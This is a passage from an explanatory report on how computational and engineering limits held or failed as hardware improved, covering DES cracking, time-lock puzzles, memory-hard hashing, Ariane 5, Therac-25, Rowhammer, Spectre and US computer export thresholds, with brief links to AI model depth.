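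If Z1T works as intended, it will do some operations with much less energy but add an architectural limit. When each output of a layer depends on only four inputs, it can draw on at most 16 numbers after two layers and 64 after three. Combining 4,096 numbers takes at least six such layers, whereas a single ordinary layer can combine them all. The conventional chip can get around this by mixing the numbers itself, but that moves work back to the part of the system that already uses most of the energy.

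## Cryptography: security by cost and security by construction

Cryptographers often have to estimate how long a limit will last, because some information must stay secret for decades. Most encryption relies on an attacker being unable to do enough computation to break it, but one method has been proven secure against any amount of computation. Many of the cryptographers' forecasts are now old enough to check.

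### Searching for a DES key

The US National Bureau of Standards (NBS, now NIST) proposed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1975 and issued it in 1977, according to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*. Banks used it for electronic transfers, among other things. A DES key has 56 bits, so there are 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys. An attacker who can guess part of a message can try keys until one decrypts the message to the expected text.

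In June 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman argued that a $20 million machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, would find a key in about half a day on average. They expected the price to fall quickly and wanted a longer key.

The Bureau disputed the cost. It had held a workshop on such a machine in 1976, and NBS recorded that speakers there predicted memory chips would grow from about 25,000 bits in 1975 to about a million in 1981. Million-bit chips went on sale in the mid-1980s, a few years later than predicted. Even on the slower schedule, a search machine would keep getting cheaper while the key stayed at 56 bits.

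In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, found a DES key with a machine that had taken less than a year to build and cost under $250,000. *Cracking DES*, EFF's book, gives the previous record as 39 days, set by a network of tens of thousands of computers. EFF announced that its machine tested more than 88 billion keys a second for 56 hours. It found the key after testing only about a quarter of all possible keys. On average, a search would have taken 4.7 days.

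Diffie and Hellman estimated in 1977 that a machine could test 50,000 keys a second for each dollar it cost. EFF's machine tested about 350,000 per dollar 21 years later, only seven times as many before adjusting for inflation. If the price of computation had halved every two years, the gain would have been over a thousandfold. The comparison understates progress because, as Rambus notes, most of EFF's budget went on one-time research and design. But it also suggests that the 1977 estimate was too optimistic, although Diffie and Hellman were right that 56 bits were too few.

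John Gilmore, who led the EFF project, predicted that better chips would only reduce the cost and that a teenager might build such a machine within five years, according to O'Reilly. In 2006, researchers in Germany built one from off-the-shelf chips for about $10,000.

Each extra bit in the key doubles the attacker's work but adds very little to the user's:

| Key length | Time to try every key at 88 billion a second |
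|---|---|
| 40 bits | 12.5 seconds |
| 56 bits | 9.5 days |
| 57 bits | 19 days |
| 64 bits | 6.6 years |
| 80 bits | 435,000 years |
| 128 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

DES's replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard of 2001, has keys of at least 128 bits. If the search speed that EFF's budget could buy doubled every two years from 1998, it would take 144 years to reach the speed needed to search all 128-bit keys in 9.5 days. A computational limit can therefore last a very long time if designers leave a large enough margin and no one finds a better method than trying every key.

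DES also stayed in use after its security had failed. Diffie (1998) predicted that people would keep using it for decades because they had invested so much in DES equipment. NIST withdrew the standard in 2005.

### An adjustable cost for passwords

Making the key longer doesn't work for passwords, because people can't memorize a much longer password every few years. Provos and Mazières (1999), in *A Future-Adaptable Password Scheme*, proposed making each guess take more computation instead.

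A well-designed website stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but hard to reverse. An attacker who steals the hashes can hash likely passwords and compare the results. Provos and Mazières's method, bcrypt, has a cost setting c and repeats a slow calculation 2ᶜ times for each hash. Raising c by one doubles the time for every guess and every legitimate login. The operating system OpenBSD initially set c to 6 for ordinary users, while settings of 10 to 12 are common today.

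Provos and Mazières didn't have to predict how fast chips would be in a given year, because administrators can raise the setting as hardware improves. They expected this to keep password systems secure well into the future, barring a major breakthrough in complexity theory. This works only if administrators do raise the setting and passwords are hard enough to guess.

Parallel hardware also helps attackers more than it helps a person logging in. If each hash takes a quarter of a second, one computer needs 29 days to try ten million common passwords, while a thousand computers need 42 minutes. The person logging in still waits a quarter of a second, because the steps of a single hash have to happen in order.

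### Repeated squaring

A time-lock puzzle gives the attacker a task that can't be split among many computers. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it until a chosen amount of time had passed (*Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, 1996). They rejected using a short key because a thousand computers would search for it a thousand times as fast, and the search could also end early by luck.

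In their puzzle, the solver squares a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number n. The Register's *Self-taught Belgian bloke cracks crypto conundrum that was supposed to be uncrackable* (2019) reproduces a small example with n = 253. Starting from 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. The third result is 3 because 16² is 256, which leaves a remainder of 3. Each squaring needs the previous result, so the work is serial and, by Amdahl's law, extra processors can't shorten it.

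The person who makes the puzzle has a shortcut. They know that 253 is 11 × 23, so they can work out that the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat at least every 10 × 22 = 220 steps. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, which is four times 220 plus 144, so the result leaves the same remainder as 2¹⁴⁴. The shortcut saves little work here, but for a puzzle with trillions of squarings the maker needs only a few thousand multiplications. Anyone who can factor n can use the same shortcut, so a quantum computer large enough to break RSA would also solve time-lock puzzles that use numbers of the same size.

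Rivest and colleagues said that repeated squaring seemed to be intrinsically sequential, but they didn't prove that no other shortcut exists. They acknowledged that some parallel work might be possible within each squaring, and that the solving time would depend on the speed of single computers. They considered this manageable because they thought consumer hardware was nearly as fast as intelligence agencies' hardware.

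### The LCS35 puzzle

In April 1999 Rivest set a puzzle of this kind, LCS35, to mark 35 years of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. It required 79,685,186,856,218 squarings with a 2,048-bit n, and he expected it to take about 35 years. In his talk *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest said he started from an estimate of 3,000 squarings a second, at which the puzzle would take about 840 years.

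Rivest assumed that the solver would switch to the fastest available computer every year. He expected chips to become 13 times as fast by 2012, with clock rates of about 10 GHz, and another five times as fast by 2034. By this forecast, the solver would do only about 7% of the squarings in the first 13 years, so the predicted finish date depended almost entirely on his guess about the speed of chips more than a decade away.

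Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer, solved the puzzle on April 15, 2019. He ran one core of an ordinary desktop processor for three years and three months, averaging about 780,000 squarings a second. That is 260 times Rivest's starting figure and about 13 times his forecast for those years.

A second team, Cryptophage, finished on May 10 after only two months, according to Rivest's slides *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019). The team used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure for a particular task.

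*GMP used during 3 and a half years to solve MIT's LCS35* (Granlund, 2019) helps to explain the error. Torbjörn Granlund leads the development of GMP, the free arithmetic software that Fabrot used. He ran two versions of a squaring test on a Pentium III from 1999, using both old and new software, and on a processor like Fabrot's, using new software.

| Change | How many times as fast |
|---|---|
| New version of GMP on the same 1999 processor | 2.7–2.8 |
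| Newer processor, with the new version of GMP | 52–63 |
| Both changes together | 140–176 |
| FPGA with a new squaring method, compared with software on a modern processor | About 10 |

The first three rows come from Granlund's timings. He attributes a factor of about five to higher clock speed and a factor of three to four to instructions that multiply 64-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. That leaves a factor of about 2.6 to 4.2 for other improvements in the processor. In the same discussion, Fabrot (2019) points out that some instructions now take fewer clock cycles.

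The split between software and hardware is approximate. Granlund guesses that more work on GMP could make it 25% faster on the old chip. The software's share would then rise to about 3.4, and the processor's would fall to between 42 and 51. Either way, faster processors contributed most of the speed-up.

Fabrot also used the timings to check Rivest's starting figure of 3,000 squarings a second. Scaled to a 500 MHz chip, the timings imply about 3,600. Rivest's estimate for 1999 hardware was therefore close, but he underestimated later improvements, even though processors never reached the 10 GHz he expected.

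The last row of the table combines a special chip with a better algorithm, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The FPGA took 70 nanoseconds per squaring, according to Desnogues (2019). Squaring a 2,048-bit number involves many smaller multiplications, and a special circuit can do many of them at once. Rivest and colleagues had mentioned this parallel work within each squaring in 1996. *Low-Latency ASIC Algorithms of Modular Squaring of Large Integers for VDF Evaluation* (Mert, Ozturk and Savas, 2020) presents squaring methods that do even more of the work in parallel.

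As far as anyone knows, nobody bypassed the puzzle's serial structure. Both solvers did all 80 trillion squarings in order, and in MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, Rivest said that only the time per squaring had fallen more than he predicted. Because the hardware forecast was wrong, the puzzle lasted 20 years instead of 35.

ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019) reports that Rivest then set a new puzzle with 2⁵⁶ squarings and a 3,072-bit n. There are also 2⁵⁶ possible DES keys. EFF's machine could try all of them in 9.5 days because it had over 37,000 units searching in parallel. The same number of squarings, done one after another at 70 nanoseconds each, would take 160 years.

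MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019) gives 15 years as the expected minimum time to solve the new puzzle. Solving it in exactly 15 years would require averaging 6.6 nanoseconds per squaring, on larger numbers than those in the first puzzle. The new puzzle therefore has a much wider margin than the first, unless someone factors n.

Some newer systems depend on a similar forecast. A verifiable delay function is a calculation that takes a set amount of serial work but produces an answer that others can check quickly. Blockchains can use one to generate random numbers that nobody can predict early. According to Supranational's *About VDFs*, an attacker must be no more than, say, ten times as fast as the public. The company and its partners have tried to ensure this by developing fast hardware themselves, so that a secret chip would have less of an advantage.

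### Memory-hard functions

Other designers have tried to reduce the advantage of specialized chips by making calculations require more memory. Bcrypt needs only about four kilobytes, so an attacker can fit many copies of it on one chip. In 2009 Colin Percival introduced scrypt, a password-hashing method that needs much more memory.

Scrypt first fills a table, computing each entry from the one before. It then reads entries in an order that depends on its intermediate results, so nobody can predict which ones it will need. An attacker who keeps only every tenth entry saves 90% of the memory but has to recompute an average of 4.5 entries for each read. Percival estimated that if an ordinary computer spends five seconds on each password, attacking scrypt with special hardware would cost about 4,000 times as much as attacking bcrypt.

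The cryptocurrency Litecoin adopted scrypt in 2011 for mining, in which computers compete for new coins by searching for hashes that meet a rare condition. Supporters hoped scrypt would keep ordinary computers competitive. But Litecoin used only 128 kilobytes of memory per hash, partly so that other computers could check results quickly. That much fits easily on a chip designed for mining, and manufacturers were selling such chips by 2014.

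In 2017 Joël Alwen and colleagues proved that scrypt's memory requirement is essentially as high as possible. The proof treats the underlying hash as perfectly random and measures memory use summed over time. It doesn't account for what memory costs, so it is consistent with Litecoin's experience, where a small scrypt table failed to keep specialized chips out of mining. A large table may still protect a password well.

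Ethereum's mining method, Ethash, introduced in 2015, used more memory. For each hash, it read about eight kilobytes from random places in a dataset that began at roughly one gigabyte and kept growing. A graphics card that could read 256 gigabytes a second could therefore compute at most 31 million hashes a second, however fast its arithmetic was.

In April 2018 the manufacturer Bitmain announced a machine built specifically for Ethash, rated at 180 million hashes a second and 800 watts. It used about as much energy per hash as a good graphics card. Later machines were several times as efficient, but Ethereum stopped using mining in 2022.

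Ethash limited the advantage of special hardware but did not eliminate it. *SoK*, a survey of hardware for cryptography, estimates that for ordinary proof of work, where memory matters little, special machines are several thousand times as fast as a CPU core and use about 250,000 times less energy.

After Bitmain announced a machine built to mine the cryptocurrency Monero in early 2018, Monero's developers changed the mining calculation so that the machine no longer worked. In 2019 they switched to RandomX, which requires miners to run randomly generated programs and use more than two gigabytes of memory. Any chip that runs such programs well has to resemble a general-purpose processor, so the designers expected specialized chips to have little advantage.

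In 2023 Bitmain announced a RandomX machine rated at 212,000 hashes a second and 1,350 watts, or about 157 hashes per joule, which is in the same range as good desktop processors. RandomX therefore resisted specialized hardware much better than Litecoin's version of scrypt did. Its success still depends on what manufacturers can build and what miners will pay for, because no theorem rules out a much more efficient chip.

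### The one-time pad

Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that an older method, the one-time pad, is secure against any amount of computation. The sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message and use it only once. To encrypt a message written in letters, the sender numbers the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, wrapping around from Z to A.

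Suppose the encrypted message is QKB. The key SGJ turns it into YES, while the key DWI turns it into NOT. A computer could try all 17,576 three-letter keys in an instant, but it would produce every possible three-letter text exactly once, so the attacker could not tell which was the real message.

Shannon proved that an attacker who sees a text encrypted with a one-time pad learns nothing about the message except its length. For any message and any encrypted text of the same length, exactly one key turns the message into that text. All keys are equally likely, so every message of that length has the same chance of producing the text that the attacker sees. By contrast, an attacker can read a DES message by trying enough keys. Under the separating test, unbounded computation therefore breaks DES but not the one-time pad, which stays secure against faster chips, parallel chips and quantum computers.

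Shannon also showed that every method with this level of secrecy needs the long key. If there were fewer keys than possible messages, an attacker could decrypt the ciphertext with every key and rule out any message that never appeared. This is a counting argument, like the proof that a model with a fixed-size state can't copy arbitrarily long strings.

The method is impractical for most uses because the key must be as long as the message. An ordinary cipher can protect a large file with a 128-bit key, but a one-gigabyte file needs a pad of eight billion random bits, which the sender has to deliver secretly beforehand. The pad also doesn't prevent tampering. An attacker who correctly guesses that QKB stands for YES can work out the key and replace the message with a false one.

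Using a pad twice breaks the guarantee. Subtracting one encrypted message from the other cancels the key and leaves the difference between the two original messages, from which a codebreaker can often recover both. In the 1940s the Soviet Union reused some of its pads, and American codebreakers eventually read all or part of about 3,000 messages. They didn't need faster hardware than the Soviets had expected, because the proof holds only if each pad is used once.

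## Engineering: built-in limits that met new hardware

Shannon's proof for the one-time pad depends on stated conditions, such as never using a key twice. Engineers' limits and safeguards also depend on conditions, but engineers don't always write those conditions down, so a new machine can violate one without anyone noticing. The cases below are selected failures. Nobody has counted the built-in limits that carried over to new machines without trouble, so the cases show how such limits can fail but not how often.

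### Internet addresses

Every packet of data on the internet carries the sender's address and the recipient's. The 1981 specification of Internet Protocol version 4 (IPv4) gives each address 32 bits, which allows 4,294,967,296 addresses, or about one for every two people alive today. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, has said he chose 32 bits in 1977 because that was enough for an experiment.

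The limit depends only on the packet's layout. The sender's address takes up bytes 13 to 16 and the recipient's takes up bytes 17 to 20. A router that expected 64-bit addresses would read the two addresses as one, so every machine along the route has to use the same layout.

Since 1981, processors have moved to 64 bits and the fastest links have gone from 56,000 bits a second to hundreds of billions, but neither change increased the number of IPv4 addresses. The organisation that manages the global supply handed out its last free blocks in February 2011.

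The internet kept growing because many devices can share an address. A home router has one public address and gives each device a private one. When a laptop opens a connection, the router replaces the private address with the public one, adds a 16-bit number to identify the connection, and records which device it belongs to so it can deliver the replies. One public address can therefore carry tens of thousands of connections at once, but outsiders can't start a connection to the laptop unless someone has set up the router to allow it.

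Kjeld Egevang and Paul Francis proposed this method in 1994 as a short-term solution. The long-term solution, IPv6, has 128-bit addresses and dates from 1995. Thirty years later, Google measured nearly half of its users connecting over IPv6. A machine that supports only IPv4 can't process IPv6 packets, so most operators have to support both.

### Unix time in 2038

Many computers store the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, a convention from the Unix operating system. The traditional format is a signed 32-bit number, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. The count will reach that value at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. One second later, a typical program that uses this format would read the date as 13 December 1901.

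This limit comes from the width of the field that stores the count of seconds in files, databases, network messages and compiled programs, not from the processor. A 64-bit count would last about 292 billion years. 64-bit processors have been common in PCs since the 2000s, but a 32-bit chip can also handle a 64-bit count in two halves, and Linux has supported this on 32-bit machines since 2020.

The old format has also survived on 64-bit PCs, where Linux has long kept its login records with 32-bit times. According to a comment in the source code of its standard C library, the fields must be the same size for 32-bit and 64-bit programs so that both can share the files. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, moved its 32-bit ARM edition to 64-bit time in 2025 but left its 32-bit PC edition unchanged, because people use that edition to run old programs.

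Programs written at different times rely on the same stored format, and a new processor replaces only one of the things that depend on it. To change the format, someone has to find every file and program that uses it. Some problems appear before the limit is reached. A bank that calculated the payments on a 30-year mortgage in February 2008 already needed dates after the limit.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

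The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into the flight sequence of its first launch, on 4 June 1996. ESA announced the results of an independent inquiry seven weeks later in *Ariane 501* (1996). The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) gives the full account.

The limit was in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Engineers had taken it almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Its software converted a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. A larger value caused an error that shut the system down, whereas the count that stops at 256 in a 16-bit AI format only gives a wrong answer.

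The conversion was safe only because Ariane 4's trajectory kept the number small. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80% and partly because they reasoned that those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

Horizontal velocity built up five times as fast on Ariane 5 as on Ariane 4, and the number became too large about 30 seconds after lift-off. At a steady rate of increase, Ariane 4 would have needed about 150 seconds to reach the same value, but the routine stopped after about 40 seconds of flight.

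The rocket's backup unit ran the same software and failed first. The active unit failed less than a tenth of a second later and then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that hadn't happened, and the rocket broke up under the air pressure.

The routine had no use on Ariane 5, where it caused the failure about ten seconds before it would have switched off. It aligned the sensors before launch, and on Ariane 4 it kept running for a while after lift-off so that the crew could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped at the last moment, as happened once in 1989. Engineers kept the feature on the new rocket because they didn't want to change software that worked.

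The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board attributed the loss to errors in specification and design. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements for the inertial system, so nobody tested the system against it. The full flight simulations used a software substitute for that system. When investigators ran the real software with the real trajectory, it failed in the same way. The board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption about the values the software would receive, and include trajectory data in specifications and tests.

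The 16-bit limit itself survived the change of rocket. The limit that vanished was the physical one that had kept the number below it.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays, and a treatment was safe only if all the machine's parts were set for the same kind of beam.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits that monitored the beam and mechanical interlocks that prevented the machine from switching it on in a dangerous configuration. These protections were built into the hardware and worked whatever the computer did, because the Therac-20 was based on a machine that doctors had already used without a computer.

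AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and decided not to duplicate all the interlocks from earlier models. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, report that the company also reused routines from those models. Its 1983 safety analysis left out remaining programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. The analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without giving a reason for the number.

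Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses. Two of the accidents happened in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986, and both patients died of their overdoses. In the April accident, the operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the setting to electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and one part of the software didn't register changes made during most of that time. The machine could then fire with some parts set for X-rays and others for electrons. AECL, the manufacturer, later measured a dose of 25,000 rads under these conditions, compared with about 200 in an ordinary treatment.

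The Therac-20 had the same error. On one at the University of Chicago, fuses had blown and breakers had tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students started using the machine. After hearing about the Texas accidents, the physicist Frank Borger found that certain sequences of edits caused this. The students had been triggering the same fault, but the protective circuits kept the beam off. The fault had looked like a minor nuisance for years, so nobody had recognized the software error from the blown fuses or the machine's safety record.

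According to Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, no official body investigated the Therac-25 accidents as a whole, so the fullest account comes from two researchers who worked from lawsuits and government documents. US regulators declared the machine defective in May 1986, and AECL recalled it in 1987 for changes that included hardware safeguards. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* quotes a later inspection of the software that found no errors in the functions controlling beam scanning and energy but couldn't provide high confidence in them. AECL therefore added interlocks that didn't depend on the computer.

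Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is "a quality of the system in which the software is used", not of the software itself. They also warn against blaming the accidents on one bug, because fixing each flaw as it appeared didn't make the machine safe. The last overdose, in January 1987, involved a different error. A one-byte counter went back to zero on every 256th pass, and the software skipped a safety check when the counter was zero.

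Manufacturers have continued to replace hardware protection with software. *The Therac-25*, Leveson's retrospective 30 years after the accidents, reports that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

### Rowhammer

Programs depend on two guarantees about memory. Reading an address shouldn't change any data, and writing to an address should change only the data stored there. Operating systems rely on both to keep programs from interfering with each other.

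DRAM, the usual kind of main memory, stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to restore it regularly, at least every 64 milliseconds in the DDR3 memory of the early 2010s. The cells are arranged in rows, and to read a row, the chip raises the voltage on a wire along its whole length, then lowers it again. DRAM can guarantee that stored data stays intact only if the rows are far enough apart, and the cells hold enough charge, that reading one row doesn't disturb its neighbours.

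As manufacturers made memory denser, cells became smaller and closer together. Kim, Daly and colleagues showed in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014) that repeatedly opening and closing one row makes cells in nearby rows leak faster. Some then lose their charge before the next refresh, and their bits flip. This happened in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, including every module from 2012 and 2013. The oldest affected module dated from 2010, according to *RowHammer* (2016), a later summary.

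The most sensitive memory cells flipped after 139,000 openings of a neighbouring row. A chip that takes 50 nanoseconds to open and close a row can do so 1.28 million times in 64 milliseconds, about nine times the number needed to flip those cells. *ColumnKeeper* (2026) reports that by 2020 the lowest number of openings needed to flip a cell had fallen to 4,800.

Kim and colleagues proposed that, each time a row opens, the memory system refresh its neighbours with a small probability. If the chance is one in 1,000 for each neighbour, the probability that a neighbour goes through 139,000 openings without a refresh is about 10⁻⁶⁰. For 4,800 openings it is 0.8%, which is far too high when an attacker can try repeatedly. The method can still work, but engineers have to raise the chance of a refresh as chips become more sensitive, much as administrators have to raise the cost setting in bcrypt.

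From DDR4 onwards, memory makers built a different defence into their chips. The chip samples the rows that a program opens most often and gives their neighbours an extra refresh (Lin, Qu and colleagues, *GPUThor*, 2026). But the chip can track only a limited number of rows, and researchers have found access patterns that get past this defence. They have also flipped bits in the newer DDR5, which has error correction on the chip.

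Two recent papers find that newer chips tend to be more vulnerable, which suggests that the underlying problem is getting worse. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) reports a separate effect, in which repeated access to a row disturbs cells that share a column with it. All 216 DDR4 chips tested were vulnerable, and in some, bits flipped within the normal refresh period. *ScaleDisturb* (2026) reports another way to produce errors, which worked on chips from all three major manufacturers.

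### Graphics chips and error correction

Most AI chips in data centres are GPUs, which have their own kinds of memory. *GPUHammer* (2025) reported the first such bit flips on an Nvidia GPU. Tests of 30 hours per section of memory produced eight flips on an A6000, a workstation GPU, and none on a laptop GPU or on an A100, a data-centre chip with a different type of memory. Lin and colleagues report using flips on the A6000 to change a model's weights and make it less accurate. The premise that a model computes the same function on every machine therefore also depends on the machine keeping the weights intact.

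Nvidia recommended error correction as the main defence. These workstation GPUs apparently store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which lets them repair a single flipped bit and detect two. But they may misread three or more flips and leave the data wrong without warning.

In September 2026, Lin and colleagues reported between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four models of workstation GPU with error correction switched off. These included 387 cases of two flips in the same 16 bytes and two cases of three flips. With error correction switched on, an A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour on average, and each one made the GPU unusable until it was reset. The team also showed that an ordinary program could use such errors to take control of the whole system.

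On the A6000, the reported rate rose from 16 bit flips per gigabyte in 2025 to more than 114,000 in 2026. Individual units may differ, but the GPU model was the same, so nearly all of the 7,000-fold increase came from a better method of attack. The low count in 2025 had made error correction look sufficient. The A100's clean result is also weak evidence of safety, because it came from the older method, and the newer study didn't test that type of memory. *ScaleDisturb* did find errors in HBM2, an earlier version of the memory in the A100.

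### Spectre and Meltdown

Chip designers use "architecture" to mean the abstract definition of what each instruction does, and "microarchitecture" to mean the circuits that carry out the instructions. Under the architecture, an ordinary program can't read the operating system's memory, and the operating system uses the same protection to keep programs out of one another's memory.

This guarantee relied on designers' assumption that an instruction has no effect on security if the processor discards its result. Fetching a value from main memory can take several hundred clock cycles. Instead of waiting, a modern processor guesses what the program will do next and runs ahead, which is called speculative execution. It also runs later instructions before earlier ones have finished. If an instruction shouldn't have run, the processor discards the result.

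But when the processor discards the work, the data it fetched stays in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently fetched data. Cached data arrives sooner than data from main memory, so a program that measures response times can infer what the processor fetched, and sometimes what a secret value was.

Researchers disclosed two families of attacks based on this, Meltdown and Spectre, in January 2018. Meltdown let ordinary programs read the operating system's memory, and *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) reports speeds of up to 503 kilobytes a second in tests. The researchers' public page, *Meltdown and Spectre*, lists nearly every Intel processor since 1995 as potentially affected, though they had tested only models from 2011 onwards. A later version of *Meltdown* adds some IBM and ARM processors, and traces the flaw to chips that check a program's permission too late.

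The Spectre attack makes another program run ahead in a way that exposes that program's data. In *Spectre Attacks*, Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) confirmed that it works on processors from Intel, AMD, Samsung and Qualcomm. It can work against error-free programs, and some recommended safety checks make those programs more vulnerable.

Operating systems could mostly block Meltdown with a software change that hides their memory from ordinary programs. That change doesn't stop Spectre, which is harder to exploit but also harder to prevent.

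Lipp and colleagues found a security problem in the actual hardware, but none in the abstract definition of the processor. Kocher and colleagues conclude that a sound solution needs new processor designs and an updated instruction set that specifies what information a chip may leak.

The processors always computed the functions that their instructions define correctly. But security also depends on what data a program can recover by measuring how long a result takes. The instruction set didn't specify timing, so designers could make chips faster in ways that leaked data.

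### Writing down what a limit relies on

A limit survives new hardware when everything it relies on is in the specification. IPv4 addresses are the clearest example, because the packet layout alone fixes their number and new hardware has to follow that layout to communicate. The safeguards failed when they depended on something outside the specification, such as the older rocket's trajectory or the Therac-20's separate circuits. Memory-hard functions have a similar weakness, because their protection depends partly on the price of memory.

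A specification doesn't guarantee that a physical device will behave as described. The DDR3 standard required memory cells to hold their data for 64 milliseconds, but Rowhammer made chips violate that requirement. To guarantee physical behavior, someone also has to test each new generation of hardware under the worst conditions it allows.

The conditions a limit relied on are also much easier to list after it has failed. The Ariane engineers identified the dangerous variable beforehand but judged it safe. Memory researchers had studied disturbance between rows for more than a decade before *ColumnDisturb* reported an effect along columns.

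The design of a standard transformer alone fixes its number of layers and so limits its serial depth, much as the design of IPv4 limits the number of addresses. With a looped model, a developer who relies on low depth as a safeguard would also have to specify the number of loops and how they share memory, and recheck both after any change to the hardware or software that runs the model.

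## Rules written in operations and rules written in design features

A legal threshold, like an engineering safeguard, has to refer to something measurable. Some thresholds for computers and AI are based on the number of arithmetic operations, either per second or over a whole training run. Others are based on the design of a chip or model.

To compare rules written in operations with rules written in design features, it helps to ask whether outsiders can check if a product exceeds the limit, whether its maker can know in advance, whether someone can comply with the wording and still defeat the purpose, and whether lawmakers have to revise the threshold when chips improve.

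### Limits on computer exports

The United States requires licences to export powerful computers to some countries, partly because such computers help design weapons. In the 1990s it measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers, with China, Russia, India and Israel in the third.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) raised the third tier's limit for civilian buyers. The Bureau raised it again in *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) and *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001), citing technological progress both times.

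| Date | Fastest computer a third-tier buyer could get without a licence |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| August 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reports seven revisions and a nearly thousandfold increase over the longer period from 1993. If chips had doubled in speed every two years, they would have become only about 16 times as fast in that time, so faster chips can't explain the whole increase.

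The last revision even anticipated servers that most of the expected suppliers were not yet making. The President's report to Congress had predicted that ten companies would soon sell servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, which come close to 190,000 MTOPS. GAO contacted all ten in 2002 and found that only Unisys was making one. Commerce Department officials had not formally studied what foreign companies could supply, because industry had made its case informally. The threshold therefore depended on lobbying and trade policy as well as on hardware.

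Another problem was that the limit applied to individual machines. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that people had linked ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time. GAO called the system ineffective for this reason. One such cluster was at a research centre in India, a third-tier country.

Officials disagreed about how much clusters mattered. The State Department thought they made control of powerful computers impossible, while a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 concluded that a cluster was not as capable as a single high-performance machine. Each view is plausible for some tasks, because clusters do well on work that splits into independent parts and badly on work whose parts have to exchange results constantly. An MTOPS figure doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of work.

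### The change of formula in 2006

In 2006 the agency, by then renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security, replaced MTOPS. Its *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the measure had not kept up with changes in computer architecture. Cheap processors had gained instructions that handled short numbers for sound and video, and counting these operations could overstate a machine's scientific performance by a factor of two.

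The new formula counts only operations on 64-bit floating-point numbers. It multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and by 0.3 for other processors. The limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second. A vector machine reached it at about 0.83 trillion actual operations a second, and any other machine at 2.5 trillion. The rule depended on both speed and a design feature because officials believed vector machines had more military value.

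The Bureau of Industry and Security also considered measuring the bandwidth of memory or of the links between processors. It rejected such alternatives because they were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

The limit kept rising under the new formula, and by 2018 it was 29 trillion, almost 40 times the original. The decision to ignore short numbers also became a problem once AI developers began to use them. Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, performs up to 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers but at most 19.5 trillion on 64-bit ones, so the 2006 formula leaves out most of the speed that makes the chip useful for AI.

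### The A800 and H800

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. In October the Bureau followed with a rule for AI chips in general, separate from the 2006 formula. The rule gave each chip a score, calculated by multiplying its operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if its score was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 met both conditions, with a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992 and links that ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

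The second condition existed because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Bandwidth is also a kind of speed, but a manufacturer can lower it without slowing the chip's arithmetic. Nvidia did this with the A800 and later the H800, which it sold to Chinese customers. These chips had the same scores as the A100 and H100 but slower links.

| Chip | Score | Links between chips, GB/s | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Licence needed for China from |
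|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | August 2022 |
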